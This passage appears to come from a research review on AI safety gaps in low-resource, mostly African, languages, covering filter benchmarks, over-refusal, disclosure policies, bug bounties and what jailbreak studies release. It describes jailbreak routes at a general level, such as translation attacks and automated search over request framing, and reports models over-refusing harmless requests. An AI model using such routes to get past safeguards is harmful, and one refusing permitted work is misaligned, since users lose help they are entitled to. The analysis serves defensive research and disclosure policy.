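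The quality of training examples can matter more than their number. In work on Hindi that the review describes, 40,000 filtered examples did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Bad examples can also make a model less safe. When another team trained open models to copy refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, jailbreak success rose in some cases, by up to 16.6 percentage points. The team attributed this to ambiguous refusals, and removing them reduced the loss of safety.

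Getting good examples is slow. For AfriGuard, three native speakers per language labelled the requests, and reviewers checked the translations. The team also needed harmful requests as training data, and it used Grok 3 to write them because some of the other models it tried refused to write about sensitive subjects. At least five months passed between the translation work and publication. A company with more money could move faster, but it would still need people who know the language well.

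Safety training also has limited effect if the model barely knows the language. The developer then has to add more text in that language during the first stage of training, which usually means waiting for a new model. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* observes that when companies improve a model's abilities in other languages, the safety work often comes later and is less thorough.

### How well filters work in African languages

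A developer can add a filter, which is usually a smaller model, without retraining the main one.

UbuntuGuard tested eight filters and seven general-purpose models. To build the test, Abdullahi and colleagues started with questions written by African experts, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should behave. Two other models then wrote a conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The team machine-translated everything and discarded poor translations, leaving 2,307 items in ten languages.

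The team scored each filter with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that really broke a rule) and recall (the share of rule-breaking conversations that the filter flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On a scale from 0 to 100, the results were:

| | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Both in an African language |
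|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight filters | 71 | 55 | 52 |
| CultureGuard, a multilingual filter | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-safeguard | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-safeguard | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| Average of the seven general-purpose models | 97 | 80 | 73 |

In African languages, CultureGuard scored no better than a filter that flags every conversation would, and the average filter did worse. The team wrote one good and one bad conversation for each question, so about half the test items should break a rule. Flagging everything would therefore give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67. Lemofouet and colleagues write in their review that CultureGuard also works in languages it was not trained on, but that ability was clearly limited in this test.

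The comparison disadvantages some of the filters, because they classify text against a fixed list of harms and can't apply new rules. Translation errors may also explain part of the drop. Native speakers checked only 20 items in each of four languages, and the team used their judgements to set a quality threshold for the rest.

A company using either OpenAI filter in African languages should probably write its rules in English, which is an easy change. Both filters did better when the rules stayed in English, and the larger one gained almost 30 points. However, DynaGuard, another filter that can apply new rules, did better when the rules were translated too.

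### Translating before filtering

Another option is to translate each message into English and run an English filter on it. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study of toxic language in which this approach worked better than multilingual filters for most low-resource languages. The large gap between English and African-language scores in UbuntuGuard helps explain why.

Translating messages into English and running an English filter on them only works if the translation is good. Abdullahi and colleagues had planned to cover an eleventh language but dropped it because nearly all the machine translations into it were unusable. If translation out of that language is just as bad, the filter would receive nonsense. Even a fluent translation can lose what made a message harmful.

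A chatbot used as the translator may also refuse to translate harmful requests, as commercial models often did when Akinode and colleagues were preparing TukaBench. A filtering system could treat a refusal as a warning sign, but it would then block any harmless messages the translator refused.

### What a crude fix could cost speakers

A developer under pressure to lower a published attack success rate could make its model refuse more often in the language tested. Speakers would then lose help with harmless requests. The studies discussed here don't document a company doing this in response to a paper, so the danger is conjecture, but there is evidence that safety training can reduce a model's usefulness more in some languages than in others.

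*Who Pays More for Safety?* compared four open-weight models with copies modified to remove their tendency to refuse. The team gave each pair harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer program, and an AI judge chose the more helpful answer. The more often the judge preferred the modified copy, the more helpfulness users had lost to safety training.

That preference was on average 19 percentage points more common in five other languages than in English for Gemma 3, and 11 points more common for Qwen2.5. When the team compared only answers of similar length, the differences fell to 13 and 8 points. Llama 3.3 showed almost no difference. Qwen3 seemed to disadvantage speakers of other languages less, but the team attributes this to safeguards that often failed to activate outside English.

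Refusals accounted for only part of the loss in usefulness. Even when both versions answered, the guarded one often gave less practical detail, which a refusal count would not show. The team tested no African languages, so these figures may not apply to them.

In TukaBench, Akinode and colleagues found a different pattern for African languages. The eight models with published results refused 48% of harmless requests in English, compared with 40% in six African languages. These requests also resembled harmful ones, so the rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use. But the models gave fewer useful answers in the African languages (just under a third of requests, compared with 40% in English) because more of their replies were off target. For speakers of these languages, poor understanding currently seems to be a bigger problem than over-refusal.

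### When a filter treats a language as suspicious

Filters can also flag harmless text because they handle the language badly. Azime and colleagues found that some filters missed a lot of harmful content in African languages, while others tended to label safe requests as unsafe. This is the closest evidence that a system may flag text simply because of the language it is in.

Even a small rise in false alarms affects many people, because most messages are harmless. Suppose people send a chatbot 100,000 messages in some language and 100 of them are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag

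- 90 harmful messages
- 4,995 harmless messages

About 98% of the flagged messages would be harmless. If the company suspended accounts after a few flags, many people could lose access just for writing in their own language.

A published finding could make this worse if a company responded by watching one language more closely without improving its filter. It could also lead people to associate the language with crime. Both effects are conjecture, and neither UbuntuGuard nor AfriGuard shows that publication has caused either. Developers can guard against the first effect by measuring false alarms on ordinary messages in the language before making a filter stricter.

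### What speakers lose if findings stay private

Withholding results can also hurt speakers, who may go on trusting a model that gives them dangerous advice. One model did give Hausa speakers such advice when it recommended toxic local products, although this doesn't show that anyone followed it. Lemofouet and colleagues identify the model as gpt-oss-20B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. A private report could help OpenAI make its next model safer, but it wouldn't help people using copies of this one. They, or whoever runs their copy, would need a public warning.

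Such a warning would also carry little risk. The danger comes from a bad answer to an innocent question, so describing it gives an attacker almost nothing to use. Researchers could name the model, the language and the products, and publish the warning in Hausa.

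## What disclosure rules and reporting channels exist?

No single rule covers a researcher who finds a language gap. In software security, researchers usually report a flaw to the vendor before making it public. Some AI evaluators have adapted that practice, but most leading AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. The few programmes that accept jailbreaks would reject most reports of language gaps.

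### How software security handles a flaw

Suppose a researcher finds a bug that lets a malicious website read a visitor's saved passwords. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports it privately to the company that makes the browser and agrees to keep it secret for a limited time, called an embargo. The company reproduces the bug and sends users a patch. The researcher then publishes the details and gets the credit. If the company does nothing, the researcher can publish once the embargo ends, which gives the company a reason to act.

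A go-between can help when a flaw affects several companies. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how the CERT Coordination Center in the United States has done this since 1988. It receives reports, arranges fixes with the affected vendors and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. Embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, and researchers could still warn other affected parties privately during them.

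All of this depends on the vendor being able to finish a specific fix before the deadline and deliver it to nearly everyone. That is usually realistic for a browser bug.

### Why a language gap fits badly

Several companies' models often have the same language gap, but the companies can't share a patch because each trained its own model. If five companies each have an independent 70% chance of finishing a repair within 60 days, the chance that all five finish in time is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A researcher who publishes on day 60 would therefore probably expose at least one unrepaired model, but waiting for the slowest company would leave all the companies' users without a warning until then.

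Repairs can also take longer than an embargo. The AfriGuard team took at least five months to go from translating its data to releasing its filters. Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because they are slow to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They may be right about English, but most of the filters tested in UbuntuGuard did badly in African languages, so a few examples would probably not be enough for those languages.

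It is also hard to tell when a language gap has been closed. A patch usually removes a software bug, but retraining a model might lower an attack's success rate from 20% to 8%. The company and the researcher could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as a fix.

Embargoes work worst for open-weight models because they don't help people running copies they have already downloaded. Under the European security standard ETSI EN 304 223, developers should have contingency plans for models they cannot easily update, according to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. A developer could release a separate filter, for example, but people would have to hear about the problem before they installed it, so repairing open-weight models involves some publicity.

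### Transluce's policy

Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has tried to write rules that allow for these differences. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

A security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- it is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable
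- malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and would gain meaningful uplift
- a specific technical fix exists and is feasible

Most of these are ordinary software flaws. Transluce also includes the small minority of safeguard weaknesses that either concern areas like offensive cyber or biological capabilities or are broad enough to be used for such purposes, such as universal jailbreaks.

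Transluce will generally disclose a new security vulnerability to the developer first and the public afterwards. If the system is publicly available, it will generally publish within 60 days of telling the developer, though the two can agree on a longer delay if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. When a vulnerability may carry over to other systems, Transluce may also tell their developers and the platforms that host the affected models, an option well suited to safety gaps in low-resource languages.

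Transluce decides case by case whether to disclose a behavioural flaw and whether to warn the developer first. Behavioural flaws cover most problems with what models say and refuse, such as hate speech, extremism, manipulation and sycophancy. Transluce considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it if disclosure is delayed, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public in the meantime. Disclosure might help people choose a safer product while being of very little use to attackers.

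The policy also has five exceptions, and most of them could matter for a language gap:

| Exception | What Transluce may do | Possible use for a language gap |
|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | Withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, or give the developer more detail than the public | Tell the developer which language is affected and the public only which group |
| Evaluation integrity | Keep back some of the test material | Save some translated requests to check that a repair works on more than the examples the developer saw |
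| Uncooperative developers | Publish without advance notice if a company has no reasonable disclosure policy with legal protection, or has retaliated against researchers | Publish without waiting for a company that offers no safe way to report |
| Binding agreements | Depart from the policy where a contract requires it | Stay silent about a gap found during confidential testing |
| Privacy | Remove sensitive personal information | Remove details of real people from sample answers |

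The exception for uncooperative developers could apply widely. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for disclosure policies at 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had none and only 18% mentioned AI risks.

### Two language gaps under the policy

In the first of the two invented findings from the discussion of uplift, a chatbot writes ethnic insults in a low-resource language. In the second, a leading model helps with a severe threat, assumed here to be biological.

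The first is a behavioural flaw, since Transluce lists hate speech as one. An attacker would learn little from a warning, while speakers of the language could use it to choose another product, so the policy favours publishing soon. Advance notice would still be worthwhile if the developer could improve its filter in that language within a few weeks.

The biological gap is harder to classify. Its subject is on Transluce's list of severe weaknesses, and if experts confirm that the answers give real uplift, it meets the first two conditions for a security vulnerability. Whether it meets the third depends on how it can be fixed. If the developer can extend an existing biology filter to the language, a specific fix exists and the developer should be told first, usually with a limit of 60 days. If the only remedy is to retrain the model on data that nobody has collected, the gap doesn't strictly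 meet the definition, even though being hard to fix makes it more dangerous.

Transluce would then have to judge the case individually. It could still withhold the details as an information hazard, and the policy lists flaws that cannot feasibly be patched as a particular reason to do so. Transluce would probably decide sensibly, but another evaluator applying the same policy could publish after 60 days.

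### What AEF-1 requires

Transluce wrote its policy partly to comply with AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard for independent evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published the standard in December 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND and SecureBio among the forum's other founding members and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

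Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy that covers vulnerabilities they discover during their independent evaluations. As Transluce describes it, the requirement does not include the 60-day limit, which Transluce chose itself. A published policy lets developers find out in advance how an evaluator will handle a flaw, and lets readers check whether the evaluator followed the policy.

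SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, shares its reports with developers before publication. Developers can point out confidential business information but have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio decides what hazardous biological material to withhold, using an existing list of subjects that models should refuse, outside advice or both. It also tells readers whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions. A language study could likewise state whether its main result would look different with the unnamed languages included.

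AEF-1 is less useful to researchers who struggle to test models at all. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the standard assumes evaluators already have sufficient access. It also does not bind university teams that have never adopted it, and university teams have produced many of the language studies.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

These policies assume that the evaluator and the developer can agree on a timetable between themselves. But in June 2026, the US government intervened over a reported jailbreak, and the public lost access to two of Anthropic's models for more than two weeks.

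On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. The order was an "is-informed" letter, an export control directive addressed to one company. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

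The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The safeguards were meant to limit certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disagreed with the order. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* quotes the company calling the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The law firm Greenberg Traurig adds that Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

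The government did not make the order public at the time (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*), so outsiders had little basis for deciding who was right. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export control law unprecedented, because the order covered merely using a model as well as transferring technology.

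The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter to block those requests, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that it also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations.

None of these accounts suggests that a low-resource language was involved, but the episode is relevant to anyone who finds a severe language gap. It shows that a developer under enough pressure can add a filter in less than three weeks, at least for a narrow problem in a field where it already has filters. It also shows that a report can hurt people who had nothing to do with the flaw. The order was aimed at foreign nationals, who include nearly all speakers of low-resource languages. If a government responded to a language gap in the same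 way, the people with the weakest protection could lose all access to the model.

### Do language gaps qualify for a bounty?

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting risks that don't count as conventional security vulnerabilities. It covers problems such as hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent, but jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It specifically rules out jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information easily found with a search engine.

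That exception would favour some language gaps over others. A researcher who showed that a particular filter doesn't cover a language could suggest extending it as a discrete remedy, but could not do the same for a model that refuses somewhat less often in that language. OpenAI also accepts reports of ways to evade account suspensions, and someone could argue that misuse in a language its monitoring can't process is one of them, although OpenAI might not agree.

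OpenAI also has a private programme for biological risks, which it made permanent in July 2026. It pays $50,000, double the previous reward, for a universal jailbreak that defeats a predefined biosafety challenge, and may pay smaller sums for partial success. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement.

A language gap would rarely amount to a universal jailbreak on a single try. Suppose the challenge had five questions and each attempt at a translated question had an independent 30% chance of getting a usable answer. The chance of getting all five on the first attempt would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. With ten attempts at each question, it would be about 87%, so whether the gap qualified could depend on how many attempts the rules allowed.

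Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks requires researchers to be accepted and sign an NDA. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a channel on the reporting platform HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without an NDA. Researchers can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes better than the severity of the risks does.

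The two invented findings would fare roughly as follows:

| Programme | Conditions for the researcher | Hate speech gap | Biological gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Open to the public | Almost certainly not | Only as an exception |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Application and NDA | No | If it works as a universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Application and NDA | No | Possibly |
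| Anthropic, cyber channel | Open to anyone, unpaid | No | No, though a gap in cyber safeguards could qualify |

In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top reward for conventional vulnerabilities in its software to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak.

Three other leading companies, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. A researcher could use these to flag one dangerous answer in Hausa, but not to describe a pattern across hundreds of requests.

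SpaceXAI provides an email address for reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is only one case, and the company may handle other reports differently. But a working channel at SpaceXAI would be especially useful because its model, Grok, had the highest rate of unsafe answers in Zhang and colleagues' test.

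### Proposals for a better system

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) draws on specialists in software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy to identify what AI should borrow from software. Its main proposals are that researchers should use standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules of engagement, that developers should run disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and that someone should build the infrastructure to pass each report to everyone affected.

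A standard report would give developers what they need to reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it is. For a language gap, it would include at least the model version, the language, how the researcher translated the requests, the number of attempts and the comprehension rate. Stanford CRFM's summary, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), adds that outsiders should be able to submit reports anonymously.

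The proposal covers flaws in general, so researchers could also use it to report the model that recommended toxic products to Hausa speakers. The model did this without being jailbroken, so a programme limited to jailbreaks would not cover such a report.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay focuses on dangerous jailbreaks and is more pessimistic about companies' motives. They argue that developers have two reasons to play down the reports they receive. A company that boasts of surviving outside tests doesn't want to confirm a universal jailbreak, and a written record of a known danger could help someone sue it later. The second reason is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Legal scholars have warned that fear of liability could deter developers from documenting risks, but this doesn't show that any company has ignored a report for that reason.

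The restrictions on researchers are better documented. OpenAI's bounty terms restrict disclosure of all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without its express consent, even after the jailbreaks are resolved. It is unclear whether a researcher who signs such an agreement can warn a second company about the same weakness. If five companies' models share a weakness in one language, a researcher who reports it to one company might therefore be unable to tell the other four.

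The essay asks developers for four changes now:

- NDAs that cover harmful outputs and full prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed delay, and let them warn governments and other affected developers
- a public standard for grading severity, ideally with appeals to an independent expert
- reporting channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm
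- routine sharing of jailbreak data and fixes between companies

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would grade it, tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set an embargo. Afterwards it would pay the researcher a bounty from a fund the companies contribute to, help the researcher publish, and release statistics on how long each model's fixes took.

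A clearinghouse would solve the problem of notifying many companies about a shared gap. It would not speed up retraining, so it would still have to decide how long an embargo should last. It would also need graders who can read the language, and it might give low priority to hate speech and bad medical advice because its severity standard would be designed around catastrophic misuse.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers respond to the reports.

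### When a researcher keeps a jailbreak secret

Researchers who reject an NDA often publish their jailbreaks on social media instead. Researchers can also announce a jailbreak but withhold the method, as the researcher known as Pliny did in July 2026 with a claimed universal jailbreak.

Withholding a jailbreak method keeps it from people who would misuse it, but outsiders then can't check whether it works on every subject, whether the answers are accurate or whether a later update has stopped it. A clearinghouse could test the jailbreak in confidence and confirm that it works without publishing the method.

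Withholding details protects less when the method is translation, because that method is already public. A researcher who announced a severe gap in "some low-resource language" would invite others to try such languages one by one. It would be safer to say nothing publicly about such a gap until the developer has had time to respond.

### Legal risk and safe harbour

Asking a model for harmful answers usually breaks a company's terms of use, even if the researcher only wants to report them. A language study may involve thousands of such requests from one account, which an automatic monitor could flag as misuse. The company could suspend the account or, in principle, take legal action.

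A safe harbour is a promise not to punish good-faith research. A legal safe harbour protects the researcher from lawsuits, and a technical one protects their account from suspension. Speakers at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* called for both. Many software companies already offer legal protection in their disclosure policies, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that it may not cover people who test for jailbreaks, because these policies often exclude jailbreaks.

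Researchers can avoid the risk to their accounts by testing open-weight models on their own computers. This may be one reason so many language studies use these models, along with cost. But commercial services then get less outside testing, even though developers could fix flaws in them for every user.

### Researchers without contacts

Even at a well-known organisation, Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to draw attention to their findings. A linguist in Lagos or Kampala who notices a chatbot giving dangerous advice in a local language is unlikely to know anyone on those teams, but may be one of the few people able to recognise the problem.

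Adan and colleagues studied 12 projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. African researchers often supplied the data, language skills and test questions, while organisations elsewhere controlled the computers, funding and access to the models. When an African team designed the tests but didn't control those resources, the project was at most partly independent. The sample is small and covers only projects with enough public documentation, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

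Researchers who rely on a company's free credits to run tests have a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, even if nobody threatens them, because it can withdraw the credits. They may also be less willing to publish when an embargo runs out, and a deadline puts no pressure on a developer that doesn't expect them to publish.

Joining a better-connected team can get a report read, but the local researcher may lose control over when and how the finding comes out. Anonymous reporting would protect them from retaliation but deny them the public credit that early-career researchers need. FLARE-AI may be the most practical option, because it lets a researcher with no contacts reach an established coordinator that the developer doesn't control.

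## Which parts of a study do researchers release, and which do they hold back?

Most recent studies of the language gap publish attack success rates for named languages and models. They differ more in how they treat the test requests and the models' harmful answers. Some teams let anyone download the requests, while others ask readers to apply for them or don't release them at all. Few say whether they told the models' developers before publishing.

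### What each part gives away

Developers, attackers and researchers who want to repeat a study can all use the same parts of it, but for different purposes:

| Part | What it gives a defender | What it gives an attacker | What replication loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General claim | A reason to test other languages | Very little, since the idea has been public since 2023 | There is nothing to test |
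| Rates by language group | The size of the problem and whether it is shrinking | A rough idea of where to start | Nobody can compare overall results |
| Rates by named language and model | Where to start repairs, and which products speakers should avoid | Which combination to try first | Studies of different languages seem to contradict each other |
| Results by type of harm | Which filters or training data to extend | Which subjects have weak safeguards | Readers can't tell a rise in insults from a rise in dangerous instructions |
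| Test requests | A way to reproduce the fault and check a repair | Ready-made attempts, especially if the team kept only those that worked | Nobody can rerun the test or check that the requests were harmful |
| Translations | Skilled work that is slow to repeat | Better wording than machine translation, if they need it | Readers can't separate weak safeguards from bad translation |
| Code | An easy way to test later models | Less work for each attempt | Settings and scoring choices stay hidden |
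| Harmful answers | Proof of what the model gave away | The help itself | Nobody can check the judge |

Holding back one part often achieves little because readers can rebuild it from the others. Anyone with the requests, the code and an open-weight model can rerun the experiment and recover the rates and the answers.

Authors can easily overlook that readers may be able to reproduce the answers a paper leaves out. In the impact statement in *Minionese*, Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that they make vulnerable combinations of language and attack accessible, but say they reduce the risk by emphasising why safeguards fail instead of optimised attacks or harmful answers. However, they released the requests, tested models that anyone can download, and set those models to choose the most likely next word every time. A reader who repeats the test should get nearly the same answers, including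 the harmful ones. Leaving the answers out of the paper therefore gave little protection, although the models are small and their answers may not be much use to an attacker.

### What nine recent papers released

Akinode and colleagues are the most open. They release the TukaBench requests, their code and the native speakers' judgements under an open licence. Three other papers hold back much more.

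*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to draw unsafe responses from a model over whole conversations in seven languages. The Amazon team tested six models from Meta, Mistral and Cohere. They left their prompts and examples out of the paper because they were sensitive, and invited readers to contact them for details.

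*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) rewrites 300 harmful questions using six kinds of persuasion and translates the results into four Indian languages, producing 7,200 prompts. The implementation is public, but the full set of prompts is available only to certified researchers who accept an acceptable-use agreement.

In *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, Xu (2026) studied classical Chinese and two regional varieties of Chinese. Xu's rule for reporting such work is to publish overall results, types of failure and defences, and withhold optimised requests and harmful answers.

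*Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) tests whether an already public jailbreak works better in a language with less data. The release includes success rates and the testing code but no harmful answers.

| Study | Test requests | What the authors say about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Akinode and colleagues | Public | The requests are based on harms already documented in Africa |
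| Zhang and colleagues | Public | They are aware of possible misuse, and the work is for ethical and academic purposes |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Public | They emphasise causes over attack recipes |
| *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* | Mostly standard requests, with the testing code released | The result makes the attack less attractive |
| Anyanwu and colleagues | Planned for later | Nothing about the effects of release |
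| Marx and Dunaiski | No release announced | No ethics statement |
| Singhania and colleagues | Readers can ask the authors | Sharing risks with researchers is the best route to a fix |
| Mondal and colleagues | Certified researchers only | Users must accept an agreement |
| Xu | Optimised requests withheld | Operational details could make the attack reusable |

Even the three teams that restricted access to their requests published rates for named languages or varieties and named models. They evidently considered the wording of a request more dangerous than the name of a language. Zhang and colleagues' results support that view, since individual requests predicted failures far better than the language alone.

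### Did the developers hear first?

Six of the nine papers don't mention telling the developers about their findings: those by Singhania, Zhang, Ifebi, Akinode, Anyanwu and their colleagues, and the one by Marx and Dunaiski. The researchers may still have contacted the developers, but readers can't tell whether the companies had a chance to act. Xu recommends notifying providers but doesn't say whether it happened. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* refers to a "responsible-disclosure posture" towards the affected companies but gives no dates and doesn't say how they responded.

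Some of these teams probably had a way to reach the developers. Akinode and colleagues thank OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for research credits and tested models from all three. The Amazon team ran its tests through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to models, so Amazon already had a business relationship with the companies that made the models it tested.

The ethics statements mostly cover issues that matter a great deal to the people who do the work, rather than what happens after publication. Anyanwu and colleagues discuss paying and warning their annotators, and requests that mention real politicians. Akinode and colleagues discuss pay, exposure to upsetting material and where the harmful requests came from.

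A conference could get authors to report their contact with AI companies by adding a short question to its submission form. The conference COLM requires authors to disclose how they used AI in their research, so Zhang and colleagues give a full account, down to the tables it helped to format. Their ethics statement doesn't say whether they contacted the five companies whose models they tested. Requiring authors to state whom they told, when, and what happened next would add perhaps three sentences to a paper.

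### Do the reasons hold up?

Singhania and colleagues call sharing risks with the research community "the most efficient path towards mitigation". That is plausible for a weakness that many models share, because no single developer can fix it everywhere. It is less convincing for the six models they tested, because outside researchers can't retrain the versions that Meta or Cohere distributes, and the team withheld the prompts that would have made its findings easiest to act on.

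Akinode and colleagues write that they invented no new categories of harm and drew on patterns already covered in news reports and academic work, such as election disinformation and scams run through religious channels. But a request that gets past a model's safeguards can add risk even when the kind of harm is familiar. The 343 locally written requests are the harder ones left after the team's filtering, in polished translations. A scammer might find a few of them useful, but most people can write a scam message without a chatbot, so the added danger is probably small.

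*Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* reports that its jailbreak worked less well in a lower-resource language, and argues that publishing this result shows attackers that translating the jailbreak isn't worth the effort. This is a good reason to publish negative results, which are of little use to attackers and keep defenders from working on the wrong problem. But the paper also reports that the untranslated jailbreak raised compliance with generally harmful requests to 80–90% on a provider the original study hadn't tested, which does help attackers. The experiment was also a pilot that included no genuinely low-resource language, so it isn't evidence that such languages are safe.

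Xu has the strongest case for withholding the requests themselves. Plain requests in English, Mandarin or a regional variety succeeded at most 8% of the time. When an automated search kept adjusting a request's framing, the rate rose to between 98% and 100%, whichever variety it used. Nearly all of the success came from the search, so the optimised requests are far more useful to an attacker than the name of any variety. If they are withheld, an attacker has to run the search, which is still possible because another team had already described the method.

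When researchers withhold the answers, readers can't check whether those answers deserved to pass. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 120, with 80 as the pass mark, and the search stopped as soon as an answer passed. In the main test on GPT-4o, 48 or 49 of every 50 successful answers scored exactly 80. If a stricter judge had scored those answers slightly lower, the success rate could have fallen sharply, and Xu acknowledges that the figure depends on how the judge is calibrated. Access to the full answers matters because the explosives example from 2023 looked alarming until another team read the whole reply.

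The access restriction in *IndicSafeEval* is harder to defend. Mondal and colleagues started from a public list of questions, rewrote them with a commercial model and used Google Translate for the rest. The paper explains each step and gives examples of prompts with harmful answers in all the languages. Someone who wants to misuse the work could therefore make similar prompts without applying for access. The restriction is most likely to hold up researchers who need the exact set to compare their results with the paper's.

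### What other researchers can check

The best evidence for open release comes from errors that later readers found. Because Deng and colleagues published their translations in 2023, Zhang and colleagues could ask native speakers to rate all 315 requests in three of the languages. Of the 945 translations, they rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, about 11% in total. Six of the worst errors had probably distorted the results, including one that turned a request about hot-wiring a car into a question about warming a car up.

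Some of the English originals were flawed too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that refuses to answer that question is being unhelpful, but it gets credit for being safe.

The same check was somewhat reassuring, because translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the request-specific gaps between languages, so the bad translations had mostly affected a few extreme cases. Nobody could have established either point from a table of success rates.

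Without a study's data, readers also can't resolve simpler problems, such as inconsistent figures. In their results section, Marx and Dunaiski report that human testers raised the success rate by 12 to 13 percentage points in two of the African languages. Their conclusion gives increases of 28.6% and 30.6% for the same languages, which don't match the earlier figures even as relative increases. The overall success rate for human testers also differs, at 75.8% in the results and 77.1% in the conclusion. Anyone with the labelled conversations could work out which figures are right.

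If Anyanwu and colleagues released their labels, they could likewise clear up how their scorers treated refusals when judging comprehension. Another researcher could compare the labels with the refusals in an afternoon. The team says it plans to release the requests, translations, labels and code in future work, but gives no date.

### What it costs to redo the work

TukaBench provides an unusually clear estimate of what other researchers lose when a team keeps its translations. Akinode and colleagues paid $0.50 for each translated request, $0.40 for each request that mixed a language with English, and $0.20 for each judgement of a model's answer. Two translators per language handled 693 requests between them, including some overlap to check consistency. At those rates, repeating the work would cost roughly:

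- translation into seven languages: 693 × 7 × $0.50 ≈ $2,430
- mixed-language requests in six languages: 343 × 6 × $0.40 ≈ $820
- three judgements each of 1,500 answers: 1,500 × 3 × $0.20 = $900

The total is about $4,150, not counting the cost of running the models or the weeks spent finding and training people. A large company could easily afford this, but a student in Kano or Addis Ababa might not be able to.

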